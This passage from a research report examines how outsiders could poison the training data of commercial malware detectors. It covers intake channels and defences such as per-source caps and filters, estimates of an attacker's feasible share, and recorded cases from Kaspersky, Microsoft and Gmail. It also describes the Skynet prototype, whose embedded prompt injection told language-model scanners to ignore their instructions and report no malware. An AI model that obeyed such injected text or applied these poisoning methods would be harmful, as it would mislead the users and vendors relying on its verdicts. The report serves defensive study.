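If a vendor takes at most k files from each source and the attacker has s sources, no more than sk planted files can get in, however many the attacker submits. With a cap of five, 360 planted files would require at least 72 sources. A vendor could also give each additional file from a source less weight, for example by counting the first as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. A thousand files from one source would then count as about 7.5.

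Bursztein's main example is Gmail, where spammers made at least four large attempts in a few months to mislead the filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. None of the malware vendors' documents describes a cap on how many files one source can contribute. Such a cap would also reduce N by excluding some of the files that security companies upload in bulk.

A limit on files per submitter also assumes that the attacker uploads the files. Shapira and colleagues consider a pattern that spreads through a public code library into other people's software, which strangers then upload. No limit per submitter would stop this, although the attacker would first have to get the code accepted into the library.

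Prevalence weighting gives more weight to files that are on many computers. If 360 planted files are each on one computer and the other 600,000 are on 50 computers on average, the planted files make up 0.06% of the files but only 0.0012% of the total weight. But common programs would dominate the set, and the model would learn less about rare files. Symantec and Microsoft have used prevalence for other purposes, but neither says that it weights training files this way.

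Weighting by prevalence also gives an attacker a reason to send false reports. Parikh and colleagues describe fake traffic meant to build a good reputation for a digital certificate. Microsoft used additional models to filter this traffic out of its training data. The volume of such data makes it hard for an attacker to supply a significant share. One hour of live data that Microsoft used to test a model contained about 8.8 million entries, so an attacker would have had to add about 89,000 to supply 1% of the total.

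### Filters and trusted files

The only measured removal rate for planted files comes from a laboratory experiment by Dolejš and colleagues. They altered malware to look harmless and added it to a stream of files waiting to enter a training set. Three models checked each file, one based on its bytes, one on its text and imported code, and one on its structure. The filter kept out any file that at least one model flagged.

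The filter removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware and kept 84.5% of the clean data. At those rates, if planted files made up 1% of the stream, they would make up about 0.053% of what passed. The structural model alone would have removed 94.2% of that malware.

The 95.6% does not apply to the most lightly altered files, which did the most damage. When these files were falsely labeled benign and made up 2.85% of the training set, the detection rate fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. The most heavily altered files reduced it only to 93.1%, even though they made up 6.73% of the training set. False positives also fell in the case with the larger drop, from 3.2% to 0.9%, so a stricter detection threshold may account for part of that drop. The researchers call the evaluation preliminary, and it used a reduced set of 12,500 files.

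The planted malware did no noticeable harm when it was correctly labeled. The filter would probably help less against the 30 harmless programs in the toy case, because its models are built to detect signs of malware.

Vendors can also filter files by how unusual they are, which can lower or raise the attacker's share. Chistyakov and Andreev say that Kaspersky's behavioural models can recognise "strange" files and refuse to classify them, which would lower q for an unusual planted file. Yang, Lie and Papernot assume a vendor that adds the most unusual new files to its training set to keep up with changes in malware. If that vendor adds the 500 most unusual of a million new files, and these include all of an attacker's 100 files, the attacker's pass rate is 1 and only 400 ordinary files get in. The planted files then make up 20% of the additions, but only 0.017% of the whole set if it already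 had 600,000 files.

A vendor can also rely on files from sources that outsiders cannot reach. If a fraction t of the training set comes from such sources, planted files' share of the whole set is (1 − t) times their share of the rest. Taking 90% of files from these sources would therefore reduce a 1% share to 0.1%. According to Chistyakov and Andreev, Kaspersky mostly collects its own training data, does not publish it, and checks labels from outside feeds against its own databases. This makes it harder to plant files through those feeds, but the data Kaspersky collects itself could include files from customers' computers and honeypots.

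Fixing the ratio of malicious to benign files gives limited protection, because someone who floods a vendor with harmless files can still take up more of the benign class, even though its share of the training set stays the same. Microsoft keeps a fixed distribution of labels in its training data, according to Parikh and colleagues, and EMBER2024 is half benign. About 53% of new files on VirusTotal initially had no detections, so 10,400 extra harmless files a day would make up 1.9% of the undetected files. If a vendor sampled its benign class from the undetected files and made it half of the training set, planted files would make up about 0.9% of the whole set.

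### How the channels compare

The table summarises the intake channels described earlier. The last column rates how well public evidence supports an estimate of an outsider's share.

| Channel | Who can submit | What the vendor knows about origin | Likely label | What limits volume | Confidence in an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scanners | Anyone | Location and a ciphered identifier, under VirusTotal's 2022 policy | Depends on the engines | The operator can remove files | Moderate for the incoming stream, low for training sets |
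| Files from customers' computers | Anyone running the product | Often a device or licence identifier | Malicious or unclear, sometimes benign | The product decides which files to request | Low, because vendors do not publish counts |
| Telemetry reports | Anyone running the product | A device identifier and the computer's own account | Depends on reputation | Number of computers the attacker controls | Moderate for common files, low for rare ones |
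| Honeypots and crawlers | Anyone who finds the honeypot or controls a web page | Internet address and a record of delivery | Mostly malicious | Few distinct files get through; 221 honeypots caught about 16 a day | Moderate for honeypots, low for crawlers |
| Exchanges between vendors | Members, or account holders on open exchanges | The contributor, but often not the original source | Mostly malicious | Membership and quality rules | Low, because one file can arrive by several routes |
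| App stores and download sites | Software developers | The publisher's account or signature | Mostly benign | Store review, where there is one | Low |
| Allowlist programmes | Customers and identified developers | Usually the company's identity | Benign | The vendor's checks | Low, though the number of files is probably small |
| False-positive reports | Almost anyone | Sometimes an account | Benign, if an analyst agrees | Analysts' time | Low, though the number of files is probably small |

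Public scanners have the best volume data, but vendors do not say what fraction of their training files comes from these scanners. Adding shares across channels would also count some files twice, since vendors and exchanges pass on each other's files.

Stores, download sites and error reports may be more useful per file than a public scanner for an attack that needs benign labels, even if they handle far fewer files. The vendor already looks for goodware there, so a harmless file is more likely to be labeled benign.

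### Published estimates

No one has published an estimate of how much of a commercial malware detector's training set an outsider could control. The closest figure for malware comes from Shapira and colleagues, who thought an attacker would need a few million files. For that reason they call direct uploading "limited in its capacity", but they still consider it possible for a large organisation or a state. Uploading three million files over a year would mean about 8,200 a day, or 0.8% of the new files VirusTotal received daily in late 2021.

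*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, 13.7% of them at cybersecurity companies. Nearly 72% said outsiders had no access to their training data, but some of them used public data. Of all respondents, 30.3% used no public data and 20.4% got less than a tenth of their training data from public sources.

These figures are upper limits on what all public contributors together could supply through those sources, and one attacker would normally have much less. The survey had no question about what checks companies apply to public data, so it can't be used to estimate q either. Its results do suggest that many experiments assume an attacker can alter too large a share of the training data. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 used attacks that altered 10% to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of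 survey respondents were in the range where public data makes up that much of the total.

Malware vendors probably depend on outside data more than most companies in the survey do, because outsiders write nearly all the malware the vendors need to detect.

### A range for one attacker

The range below is for one outsider who submits files for a year to a vendor whose training set is about the size of SOREL-20M.

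| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Other files in the training set (N) | 20 million | Size of a published industry dataset, assumed to suit this vendor |
| Files submitted in a year (n) | 1,000 to 100,000 | Assumed |
| Pass rate (q) | 0.01 to 1 | Assumed |

These inputs give a share between 0.00005% and 0.5%. An attacker who submitted 10,000 files with a pass rate of 0.1 would get 0.005%.

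Measurements partly support the assumed number of files. A hundred thousand files a year would be only 0.03% of VirusTotal's new files at the late-2021 rate, so VirusTotal could receive them without an obvious change in volume. Microsoft's 2013 count of thousands of crafted files and suspect reports a month suggests that tens of thousands a year is realistic, though that count combined all the senders Microsoft noticed.

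There is much less evidence for the pass rate. The filter that Dolejš and colleagues tested let through 4.4% of the most heavily altered files, but a vendor's other steps could lower or raise the overall rate. That rate would be zero if the vendor took no training files from the channel the attacker used. Most attackers would probably fall in the lower half of the range, because near-copies are easy to make and vendors can easily remove them.

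The size of the training set matters just as much. With 600,000 other files, the same values of n and q put the outsider's share between 0.002% and 14%. A small vendor or a research group that trains on public uploads could therefore be far more exposed than a large vendor.

In the set of 20 million, the 0.06% rate from *Weaponizing Ground Truth* is near the top of the range. The attacker would need about 12,000 planted files, which would take 120,000 submissions at a pass rate of 0.1. If 100 planted files were enough regardless of the size of the set, 10,000 submissions would suffice even at a pass rate of 0.01.

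## Recorded attacks on vendors' automated systems

The two best-documented attacks on antivirus automation involved few files. Kaspersky received several dozen in 2012, and Microsoft described about 2,300 in 2013. In both cases, the company's product blocked harmless software on customers' computers. The companies' accounts suggest that detection rules and file comparisons were the cause, and neither company reported that a trained model changed. A claim about poisoned models in a 2020 ransomware case has almost no evidence to support it. The clearest attempts to mislead a trained filter involve email.

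### Three false detections at Microsoft

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag three harmless programs as malware. The abstract of Jia and Batchelder's conference talk lists them as an installer for a Brother printer, a service program from Epson, and a utility called File Scout. The false detections affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Within eight hours, Microsoft had corrected the detections, released fixes and started to investigate. It found that hundreds of crafted files had reached its systems the day before.

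Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, described that day to Reuters two years later. Many customers had called to complain that the product had quarantined printer software. He needed about six hours to work out that the printer code looked very similar to a file Microsoft had already judged malicious. As Reuters paraphrased him, someone had put "bad code" into a legitimate file. The conference abstract more precisely describes clean files containing fragments of detection patterns used by Microsoft and other vendors, so the files may have done no harm to anyone who ran them.

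According to the slides by Batchelder and Jia, about 300 of these crafted clean files arrived through VirusTotal between 6 March and 12 April. Nobody had seen them on a victim's computer, but many vendors still shared them with each other and wrote signatures for them. Microsoft's automation misclassified the altered files as disguised malware and generated a "proactive" signature, a type that can match more than one file. The signature covered clean code, so it also matched legitimate software. A partner company that had copied a signature from Microsoft then had a false positive too.

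The timing fits signature automation, since a rule can reach customers within a day. Microsoft also had an automatic classifier that assigned verdicts, but Batchelder and Jia do not explain how it worked. It may have included a trained model that misjudged the crafted files. However, a model can misjudge a file without having been trained on it, and nothing in Microsoft's account suggests the files changed the classifier.

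Batchelder and Jia list several safeguards against false positives, including a validation process for new signatures, large collections of clean files and live monitoring. Whichever of these Microsoft had in March did not stop the three detections from reaching customers. The clean collections may have lacked the printer programs because goodware is hard to collect.

Microsoft assumed that the sender was looking for weaknesses in its automation. If so, the problems hundreds of thousands of customers experienced may have been a side effect of that testing.

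### Junk files and a contaminated test set

A second wave began on 29 April 2013 and was still going on when Batchelder and Jia gave their talk in October. The sender submitted about 2,000 junk files, again through VirusTotal and using Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. The files exploited a type of signature that relied on a short checksum. Unrelated files can have the same checksum, so a signature written for a junk file might also match a useful program.

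Microsoft had what it called an "almost" false positive. The slides show that a signature for one junk file also matched VisualBoyAdvance, a legitimate program that runs old Nintendo games. This is probably the case Microsoft meant. Another junk file shared a signature with a piece of real malware.

Many vendors also shared the junk files and wrote detection signatures for them, and some passed the files to outside testers. Two crafted files turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, a German laboratory that grades antivirus products. Andreas Marx of AV-Test investigated how they got there. Vendors give files to aggregators, who share them with testers and other vendors. Testers choose which files to use but ultimately trust the vendors that supplied them.

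This contamination could reinforce the original mistake. A product that correctly ignored the two files might score worse in the test, so its maker would have a reason to detect them. Batchelder and Jia warned that the test inflated the files' apparent value and encouraged useless detections. Anyone who labels training files by how many engines detect them would then count those detections too.

The two waves total about 2,300 files in seven months, or roughly 330 a month. That is well below the thousands of crafted files and suspect telemetry reports a month mentioned earlier. Batchelder and Jia do not explain the gap, but the higher figure may include telemetry or files from other senders. Batchelder later told Reuters that his team found hundreds and eventually thousands of altered files over several months, which fits the two waves better. Journalists have also reported about 10,000 poisoned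 files a month, but that figure is in neither the slides nor the abstract. The monthly figures are therefore a weak basis for estimating how many files one attacker would send.

### What Microsoft searched for and changed

Batchelder and Jia worried most that someone could use the weaknesses discovered in the first two waves to make a vendor block one chosen company's software. As far as they knew, this had not happened yet, and the slides present it as the future, "weaponized" stage.

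Microsoft searched the previous three months for small false positives that might have been trial runs of the attack. It found six suspicious events, but none was conclusive.

Microsoft also looked for false telemetry by monitoring the computers that sent reports through Tor, about one in 100,000 of those running its products. They seemed to be infected four times as often as other computers but sent junk reports at only a tenth of the usual rate. Microsoft found no false reports this way, but the search would have missed any that arrived over ordinary connections. The slides also list Tor among the methods Microsoft had seen senders use for telemetry, which is hard to reconcile with finding no false reports. It is unclear whether Microsoft ever confirmed one.

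The company made several changes:

| Problem | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|
| Broad signatures written for crafted clean files | Recognise such files automatically and use only narrower signatures for them |
| Signatures that could match an unrelated file | Require a match on SHA-1, a much longer hash |
| Possible false telemetry | Monitor for unusual patterns |
| Crafted files that gained importance as vendors shared them | Require a statement of where each sample came from, stop giving "credit" for detections, raise awareness, and set up a working group with other vendors |

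"Credit" presumably meant treating another vendor's detection as a reason to detect the file.

The changes to signatures limit the damage from a wrong verdict, but they do not correct a wrong label in the corpus. If Microsoft had stored a crafted clean file as malware, a later model could still have trained on it. Checking a file's origin or recognising crafted files on arrival would help with both problems. Batchelder and Jia do not mention whether Microsoft removed the known crafted files from its stored data.

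Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit. "It doesn't really matter who it was," he told Reuters, because the whole industry had built its systems on trust and needed to fix that.

### Kaspersky's false positives in 2012

In November 2012, four months before Microsoft had a similar problem, Kaspersky's products flagged three popular programs: the client for the online game store Steam, the game centre of the Russian internet company Mail.ru, and the Chinese messaging program QQ. Kaspersky published its explanation in 2015 in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*.

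In the several months before the false positives, Kaspersky received several dozen slightly altered copies of these programs through VirusTotal and other exchange channels. Someone had added malicious code to the copies. Kaspersky judged them malicious and stored them in its malware database. Its system did not flag the genuine programs until their makers released updates. It then compared the new versions with the database, found very similar files and flagged the updates as malware.

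This is closer to poisoned training data than the Microsoft case, because the altered files stayed in a collection and influenced the verdict on a different file months later. Kaspersky's label for the altered copies was arguably correct, since they contained malicious code, but it was a mistake to extend that label to the genuine programs.

Still, comparing a new file with stored ones does not require a trained model. Kaspersky does not explain how its comparison worked, and a simple search for the closest match would produce the same error. A single stored file can cause this error in such a search, however large the database. Several dozen files would be less than 0.001% of a training set of 20 million, far below the rates in most of the laboratory studies.

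The company improved its detection algorithms afterwards. It says that altered files continued to arrive through 2013 and that other vendors also received them and wrongly flagged them as malware.

Two other antivirus companies gave Reuters similar accounts. Avast found many altered network drivers, with separate copies for different language versions. AVG's former chief technology officer, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, described waves of bad samples that came about four times a year for roughly four years, the last in early 2013. He said the problem stopped after AVG set up special filters and improved its detection engine.

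Kaspersky, AVG and Microsoft might have faced the same sender at different times, but none of them published enough about the files for outsiders to compare them. In October 2013, leading vendors met privately at the Virus Bulletin conference in Berlin, where Microsoft had also presented its findings. Kaspersky says they exchanged information, discussed possible motives and tried to agree on a plan. They did not identify anyone. One theory at the meeting was that another antivirus vendor was responsible. A second was that a powerful malware author was studying the products to evade them.

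### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of tricking rivals into flagging harmless files on and off for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. Kaspersky researchers allegedly spent weeks or months at a time studying how competitors' products worked so that they could fool them.

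According to the two, Eugene Kaspersky, a co-founder of the company, ordered some of the attacks, partly to gain market share and partly to punish smaller rivals that he thought were copying his software. They said the sabotage increased after complaints about copying, including the company's public experiment with fake detections in 2010, brought little change. Microsoft was allegedly a useful target because many smaller vendors followed its verdicts.

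Kaspersky called the allegations "meritless and simply false". It said it had never run such a secret campaign and had itself been a victim in 2012. It also told Reuters that it did not believe any antivirus company was behind the attacks, because such attacks would harm the whole industry.

The story depends heavily on the two employees. They asked to remain anonymous, said they belonged to a small group that knew about the operation, and declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to Microsoft's false detections of printer software, and Batchelder would not comment on whether Kaspersky was involved.

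The employees' general description matches what Microsoft and Kaspersky had experienced. This only weakly supports their account, because Batchelder and Jia had presented the method at a conference almost two years earlier, and anyone in the industry could have known about it. The period the employees gave for the worst attacks also overlaps with AVG's four years of bad samples, but so would the activity of any other sender at the time.

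Kaspersky's own false positives do not prove that it didn't attack other vendors either. The account of them comes from Kaspersky itself, and it could have been attacked even if it had also attacked others.

Others in the industry doubted that Kaspersky was responsible. In SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Denies Faking Malware to Hurt Competitors*, Liam O'Murchu of Symantec said his company had investigated the attacks and Kaspersky was not among its suspects. He did not name the suspects or give his evidence. Boris Sharov of Dr.Web told Krebs on Security (2015) that it was not clear to him that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked a rival. He seemed to think that such an attack would depend on how well the targeted company analysed files itself.

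John Hawes of Virus Bulletin argued in the same SecurityWeek article that a vendor would gain little, because damaging a rival's reputation would require making a really important file look malicious, such as one that Windows needs to run. His argument is fair for the printer software but weaker for Steam and QQ, which had very many users, and it doesn't apply if the motive was revenge.

Hawes also said that false alarms in Virus Bulletin's tests used to spread quickly to other products, but that this had become much less common in the previous year or two as automation improved. Security executives similarly told Reuters that vendors had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and were spending more on removing false positives. If these accounts are right, the attacks of 2012 and 2013 would have been harder to repeat by 2015.

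### The "VirusTotal Poisoning" case

*ATLAS* (2020), the American research non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples of it had reached a virus-sharing platform in a short time.

The samples had equivalent text strings and the same compile time, the date stored in a program when it is built. Their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had turned one original file into many variants with a tool that automatically rewrites code. Some of the variants did not run, but vendors still classified them as the same ransomware.

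The claim about machine learning appears in MITRE's original entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, which lists four steps. The first three are making the variants, uploading them and having several vendors label them. The fourth is "Poisoning the ML model(s) used to identify and classify this ransomware family". In another version of the entry, MITRE makes the weaker claim that the last step was poisoning the dataset that the models use.

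Neither version offers evidence for its claim. The original credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee with the report and lists its source as "None". The current catalogue has no references for the case and describes the actor as unknown. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's description and credits McAfee, so it does not independently confirm the incident.

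MITRE does not name any vendor that found the variants in a training set or whose model changed. It also does not give an example of a wrong verdict or say how many variants there were. Deduplication may have removed many of the variants.

It is also unclear whether training on these files would have done harm. The variants came from real ransomware, so "malicious" was a reasonable label even for those that did not run. A model trained on them might have become better at recognising rewritten copies, as Košťál and Jureček's detectors generally did after training on correctly labelled disguised malware. But it might also have learned to treat traces of the rewriting tool as signs of malware, and those traces could appear in harmless programs too.

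McAfee may have had good but unpublished reasons to suspect an attack. But the same pattern of uploads could have come from someone testing the rewriting tool or checking which variants the engines missed.

ATLAS also includes the case of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that could learn from its conversations. Users bombarded Tay with abusive messages, and it began to write similar ones, so Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. A backdoor in a malware detector would be much harder to notice than the change in Tay's replies, which anyone could read.

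### Gmail's spam filter

The closest recorded parallel involving a trained filter comes from Gmail. Users can report that a message is not spam, and these reports can influence how the filter judges later messages. Bursztein, who worked on protecting Google's services from abuse, says some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of their own spam as legitimate. The four large attempts mentioned earlier took place between late November 2017 and early 2018.

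These attempts are better evidence of poisoning than the antivirus cases in one respect, because the target was clearly a learned filter. But Bursztein calls them attempts and does not report that any of the four succeeded. He also gives no figures for how much spam reached inboxes before and after them.

Gmail's design also gave it some protection, because it combined several trained classifiers with a reputation system and other methods. Spammers who skewed one of these would still have had to get past the rest.

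The spammers could supply the label they wanted, unlike someone who uploads a file to VirusTotal. The nearest equivalent at an antivirus company is a false-positive report, which analysts at some vendors check first. Bursztein says attackers could use the same tactic to make a detector accept particular malicious programs, but he gives no example.

He recommends running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same messages before release to see how far their verdicts differ. A sudden increase in accepted spam after a wave of false reports would strongly suggest that the reports had worked, but would not prove it, because the new classifier would also have learned from ordinary mail.

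The other check is a "golden dataset", a fixed set of carefully chosen attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must label correctly. Like antivirus vendors' pre-release tests, it could miss a narrow change, such as one that affected only one spammer's messages.

### Instructions aimed at a language model

According to MITRE, Check Point Research reported in June 2025 on a malware prototype called Skynet, which a user in the Netherlands had uploaded to VirusTotal. The file contained a prompt injection, which is text intended to make any language model that reads it ignore its previous instructions, and in this case also report that it had found no malware.

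The attack did not work on the models that Check Point tested. The malware also seemed unfinished, because it collected files from the computer but did not send them anywhere. MITRE describes the attacker as unknown.

Prompt injection does not change the model, so even a successful attack would have been poisoning only if a vendor had then used the model's wrong verdict to label the file for another detector's training set.

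The table sets out how far the evidence goes in each case.

| Case | Files or reports received | Labels or signatures changed | Learned model shown to change | Attacker known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, 2012 | Yes, several dozen altered programs | Yes, Kaspersky flagged genuine updates | No | No |
| Microsoft, March to April 2013 | Yes, about 300 crafted clean files | Yes, with three false detections on 7 March | No | No |
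| Microsoft, from April 2013 | Yes, about 2,000 junk files | Yes, many vendors wrote signatures; Microsoft reported a near miss | No | No |
| AVG and Avast | Yes, according to executives | Unclear, though executives described attempts to cause false positives | No | No; two former employees blamed Kaspersky, which denied it |
| "VirusTotal Poisoning", 2020 | Yes, an unstated number of ransomware variants | Yes, several vendors labelled them | Claimed in one version of the entry, without evidence | No |
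| Gmail, 2017 to 2018 | Yes, at least four large waves of user reports | Yes, in that spammers supplied false "not spam" reports | No | Only as spammer groups |
| Skynet, 2025 | Yes, one malware prototype | None reported | No, and the attack was not aimed at training | No |

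## Why so few cases are on record

No public record shows that an outsider has changed a trained malware detector by planting files. Such attacks may be rare, or they may happen without anyone outside the vendor hearing about them. The table lists five possible explanations, several of which could be true at once.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Poisoning is hard | Vendors find planted files that had no effect |
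| Evading a detector is cheaper | Criminals pay for tools that disguise and test malware, and old tricks still work |
| Criminals avoid sharing files with vendors | Malware authors rarely upload their own work to sites like VirusTotal |
| Poisoning happens unnoticed | The known cases are the conspicuous ones |
| Vendors notice it but do not publish | Cases come out late, through journalists or anonymous surveys |

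### What practitioners report

Anonymous surveys can reveal attacks that companies never announced, but few have asked about poisoning. Those described here covered many industries, and only a minority of their participants were in cybersecurity.

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity, for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). When asked which attack on machine learning would affect their organisation most, ten chose poisoning, the most common answer, and four chose backdoored models. These votes reflect what the organisations worried about and don't show how many had experienced either attack. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer about their tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their machine learning systems. An organisation without those tools could easily overlook a poisoned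 model.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022). Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but most of them described something else, such as a data breach, or gave no usable details. Only two people (1.4%) described poisoning, and neither mentioned an outsider sending files to a malware vendor. One wrote vaguely about systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other said that workers who labelled the training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and had stalled or sabotaged the work.

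A third participant described a case closer to malware detectors, in which one malware family had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the previous one. The participant blamed a badly configured filter rather than an attack. The company noticed the problem because overall performance fell, which would not happen with a well-made backdoor.

Only 15 of the survey's 139 respondents worked in IT security. Even if one in ten people in that field had experienced poisoning, a random sample of 15 would have about a 21% chance of including no one who had. The survey therefore can't show that poisoning is rare among security vendors.

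*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, the larger survey of 271 practitioners, also asked about circumventions but gives no count. It also asked participants to rate how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers did not use the answers, which were spread around the middle of the scale in a way that suggested guessing.

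In one study, only 4.7% of participants let outsiders access both the training data and the data that the finished model judges. Most backdoor attacks need access to both, so the researchers suggest that limited access may help explain why so few incidents are known. This explanation doesn't apply to malware detectors, which have to train on outsiders' files and judge them.

For the most recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security education were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. The sample is far too small to show how common poisoning is.

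### What attackers do instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence that real attackers use the methods researchers study. Many of those methods rely on gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change a model's output. The paper reports no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures.

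They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for roughly 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training set. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades and still worked.

These results concern evasion of a phishing detector, so they are only indirect evidence about poisoning, but they suggest that many attackers don't need elaborate methods. When the researchers considered whether real attackers compute gradients, they answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work for the lack of evidence of gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors.

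Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker will choose the method that works with the least effort. Poisoning seems to take more effort than the alternatives because it is slow and the attacker usually can't confirm that enough files reached the training data. Even if poisoning succeeds, the backdoor affects one model, and products often have other layers of defence, such as signatures and behaviour monitoring. Someone who disguises finished malware can test it against current products and find out the same day whether it gets through.

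Criminals can also buy this kind of testing. On the website AVCheck, they could test malware against many antivirus engines before using it, "without raising alarms", according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. Dutch police called it one of the most widely used services of its kind, according to INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*. The US Justice Department seized the site on 27 May 2025 with Dutch and Finnish help, The Hacker News (2025) reported. It also seized related sites that offered "crypting", which means using software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. Police found payment details in AVCheck's user database, according to TechNadu's *Operation Endgame*, so at least some users were willing to pay.

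Malware authors who test unfinished files on VirusTotal may give vendors a copy before the attack starts. AVCheck's popularity is consistent with criminals avoiding sharing files with vendors. But some authors do test on VirusTotal and revise the files that engines catch, according to the study of its 2021 feed.

Criminals' reluctance to share files is a weak explanation for the lack of poisoning cases, because an attacker could upload harmless files for vendors to collect and keep the malware private until it was ready. However, the demand for private testing is good evidence that many criminals prefer evasion to poisoning.

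### Why a backdoor would be hard to notice

Suppose a detector scans a million malicious files and misses 2% of them, or 20,000. If a backdoor lets through another 100 files that carry the trigger, the miss rate rises to 2.01%, which is well within normal variation.

An analyst who examined one of those 100 files would see malware that the model had missed, which could have many ordinary explanations. The file might belong to a new family, be well disguised, or have scored just below the detection threshold. The vendor would probably write a signature and add the file to the next training set as malicious. If it did this with enough of the files, it could weaken the backdoor without ever learning that there was one.

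A vendor could confirm an attack by retraining its detector without the suspect files, but it would first have to notice that the malware its detector missed shared a rare pattern with some of the training files labelled benign. Siva Kumar and colleagues list forensic methods for compromised models among the things industry still lacked in 2020.

Poisoning that makes a detector block harmless software is much easier to notice than poisoning that makes it miss malware, because customers complain. The attacks on Kaspersky and Microsoft were discovered this way. The public record would look the same whether less noticeable attacks were missed or never happened.

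### What vendors have to disclose

A vendor that finds planted files in its training data may have no duty to tell the public. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) know of no established procedure for reporting AI security incidents. Their paper, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, since updated with 2026 data, proposes a standard format, which the European standards body ETSI has chosen as the basis for a standard. A common format makes reports easier to compare but does not require anyone to file them.

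The European Union's AI Act requires some reports of serious incidents, but Article 55, the provision that Bieringer and colleagues cite, covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It would not normally apply to a model that only classifies malware.

Broader security laws may apply, depending on the damage. Companies listed in the United States must disclose cybersecurity incidents that would matter to investors, but a few hundred planted files probably would not. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. This might well include a backdoor that criminals were using, but probably not planted files that the vendor removed before training. The reports go to authorities, who need not publish them.

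Bieringer and colleagues propose a definition of an incident that would also leave out many attempts, because it requires actual harm, for example to people, property or critical infrastructure. A vendor could record an unused backdoor as a vulnerability instead.

Public databases are unlikely to include an attack on a malware detector unless someone has already written about it publicly. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine databases and found that most rely on media articles instead of reports from the organisations involved. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports 1,366 distinct incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2026, but these also include harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

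One of the nine databases used anonymous reports. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues combined newly collected incidents with earlier reports and had only 32 in total. They complain that published accounts leave out crucial information about the company and its system.

The incidents of 2012 and 2013 also show that vendors can know about attacks long before the public does. Kaspersky took more than two years to publish its explanation, and Microsoft took about seven months. Both cases involved visible mistakes on customers' computers. A vendor that quietly removed a backdoor would have even less reason to publish, and might worry that doing so would tell attackers what had worked.

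### How much the lack of reports shows

The best-supported explanation for the shortage of cases is that evasion is cheaper than poisoning. Criminals pay for evasion, and it works quickly and against several products at once. Poisoning is probably also difficult, at least at large vendors, but that depends on the pass rate, which is unpublished. Attacks on signature automation are well documented as having been disclosed late, and the same is plausible for attacks on trained models. Backdoors may also go unnoticed, but there is no direct evidence of this, and there is unlikely to be any unless someone searches vendors' training sets for them.

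How much the silence should change one's mind depends on how likely an attack would be to become public. Let d be the chance that the vendor recognises a successful attack, and r the chance that a recognised attack is reported publicly. If there have been n successful attacks and each comes to light independently, the chance of seeing no reports at all is

(1 − dr)ⁿ

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that ten successful attacks of a certain kind have taken place, and an 80% chance that there have been none. They then learn that there are no confirmed reports. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability:

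0.2(1 − dr)¹⁰ / (0.2(1 − dr)¹⁰ + 0.8)

The table uses invented values for d and r.

| Type of attack | d | r | Chance of no reports after ten attacks | Revised probability of ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor at a vendor that rarely looks for one | 10% | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Backdoor at a vendor that looks carefully | 50% | 20% | 35% | 8% |
| Poisoning that blocks popular software | 90% | 30% | 4% | 1% |

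The lack of public cases barely changes the estimated number of successful backdoor attacks if vendors rarely recognise or report them. It is strong evidence against ten successful poisoning attacks that made detectors block popular software, although a single such attack would still have a 73% chance of staying out of the public record.

The lack of reports is also stronger evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. With the values in the first row, the chance of no reports falls from 90% after ten backdoors to 37% after a hundred. In practice, the reports would not be independent, because vendors use similar tools and have similar reasons for secrecy. If none of them look for backdoors, even a hundred could go unreported.

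The calculation concerns only how often attacks have succeeded. A detector could be easy to poison yet have no recorded cases because evasion has worked well enough for attackers so far. If better detectors made evasion harder, poisoning could become more attractive, and the lack of past reports would then be a poor guide to how often it happened.

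## Comparison with poisoning the web data used for language models

Language models learn mostly from text that strangers published on the web, so their developers have much the same problem as antivirus vendors. Outsiders can study the problem more easily in language models, because several large web datasets are public and researchers can train their own models on them.

### Expired domains and timed edits

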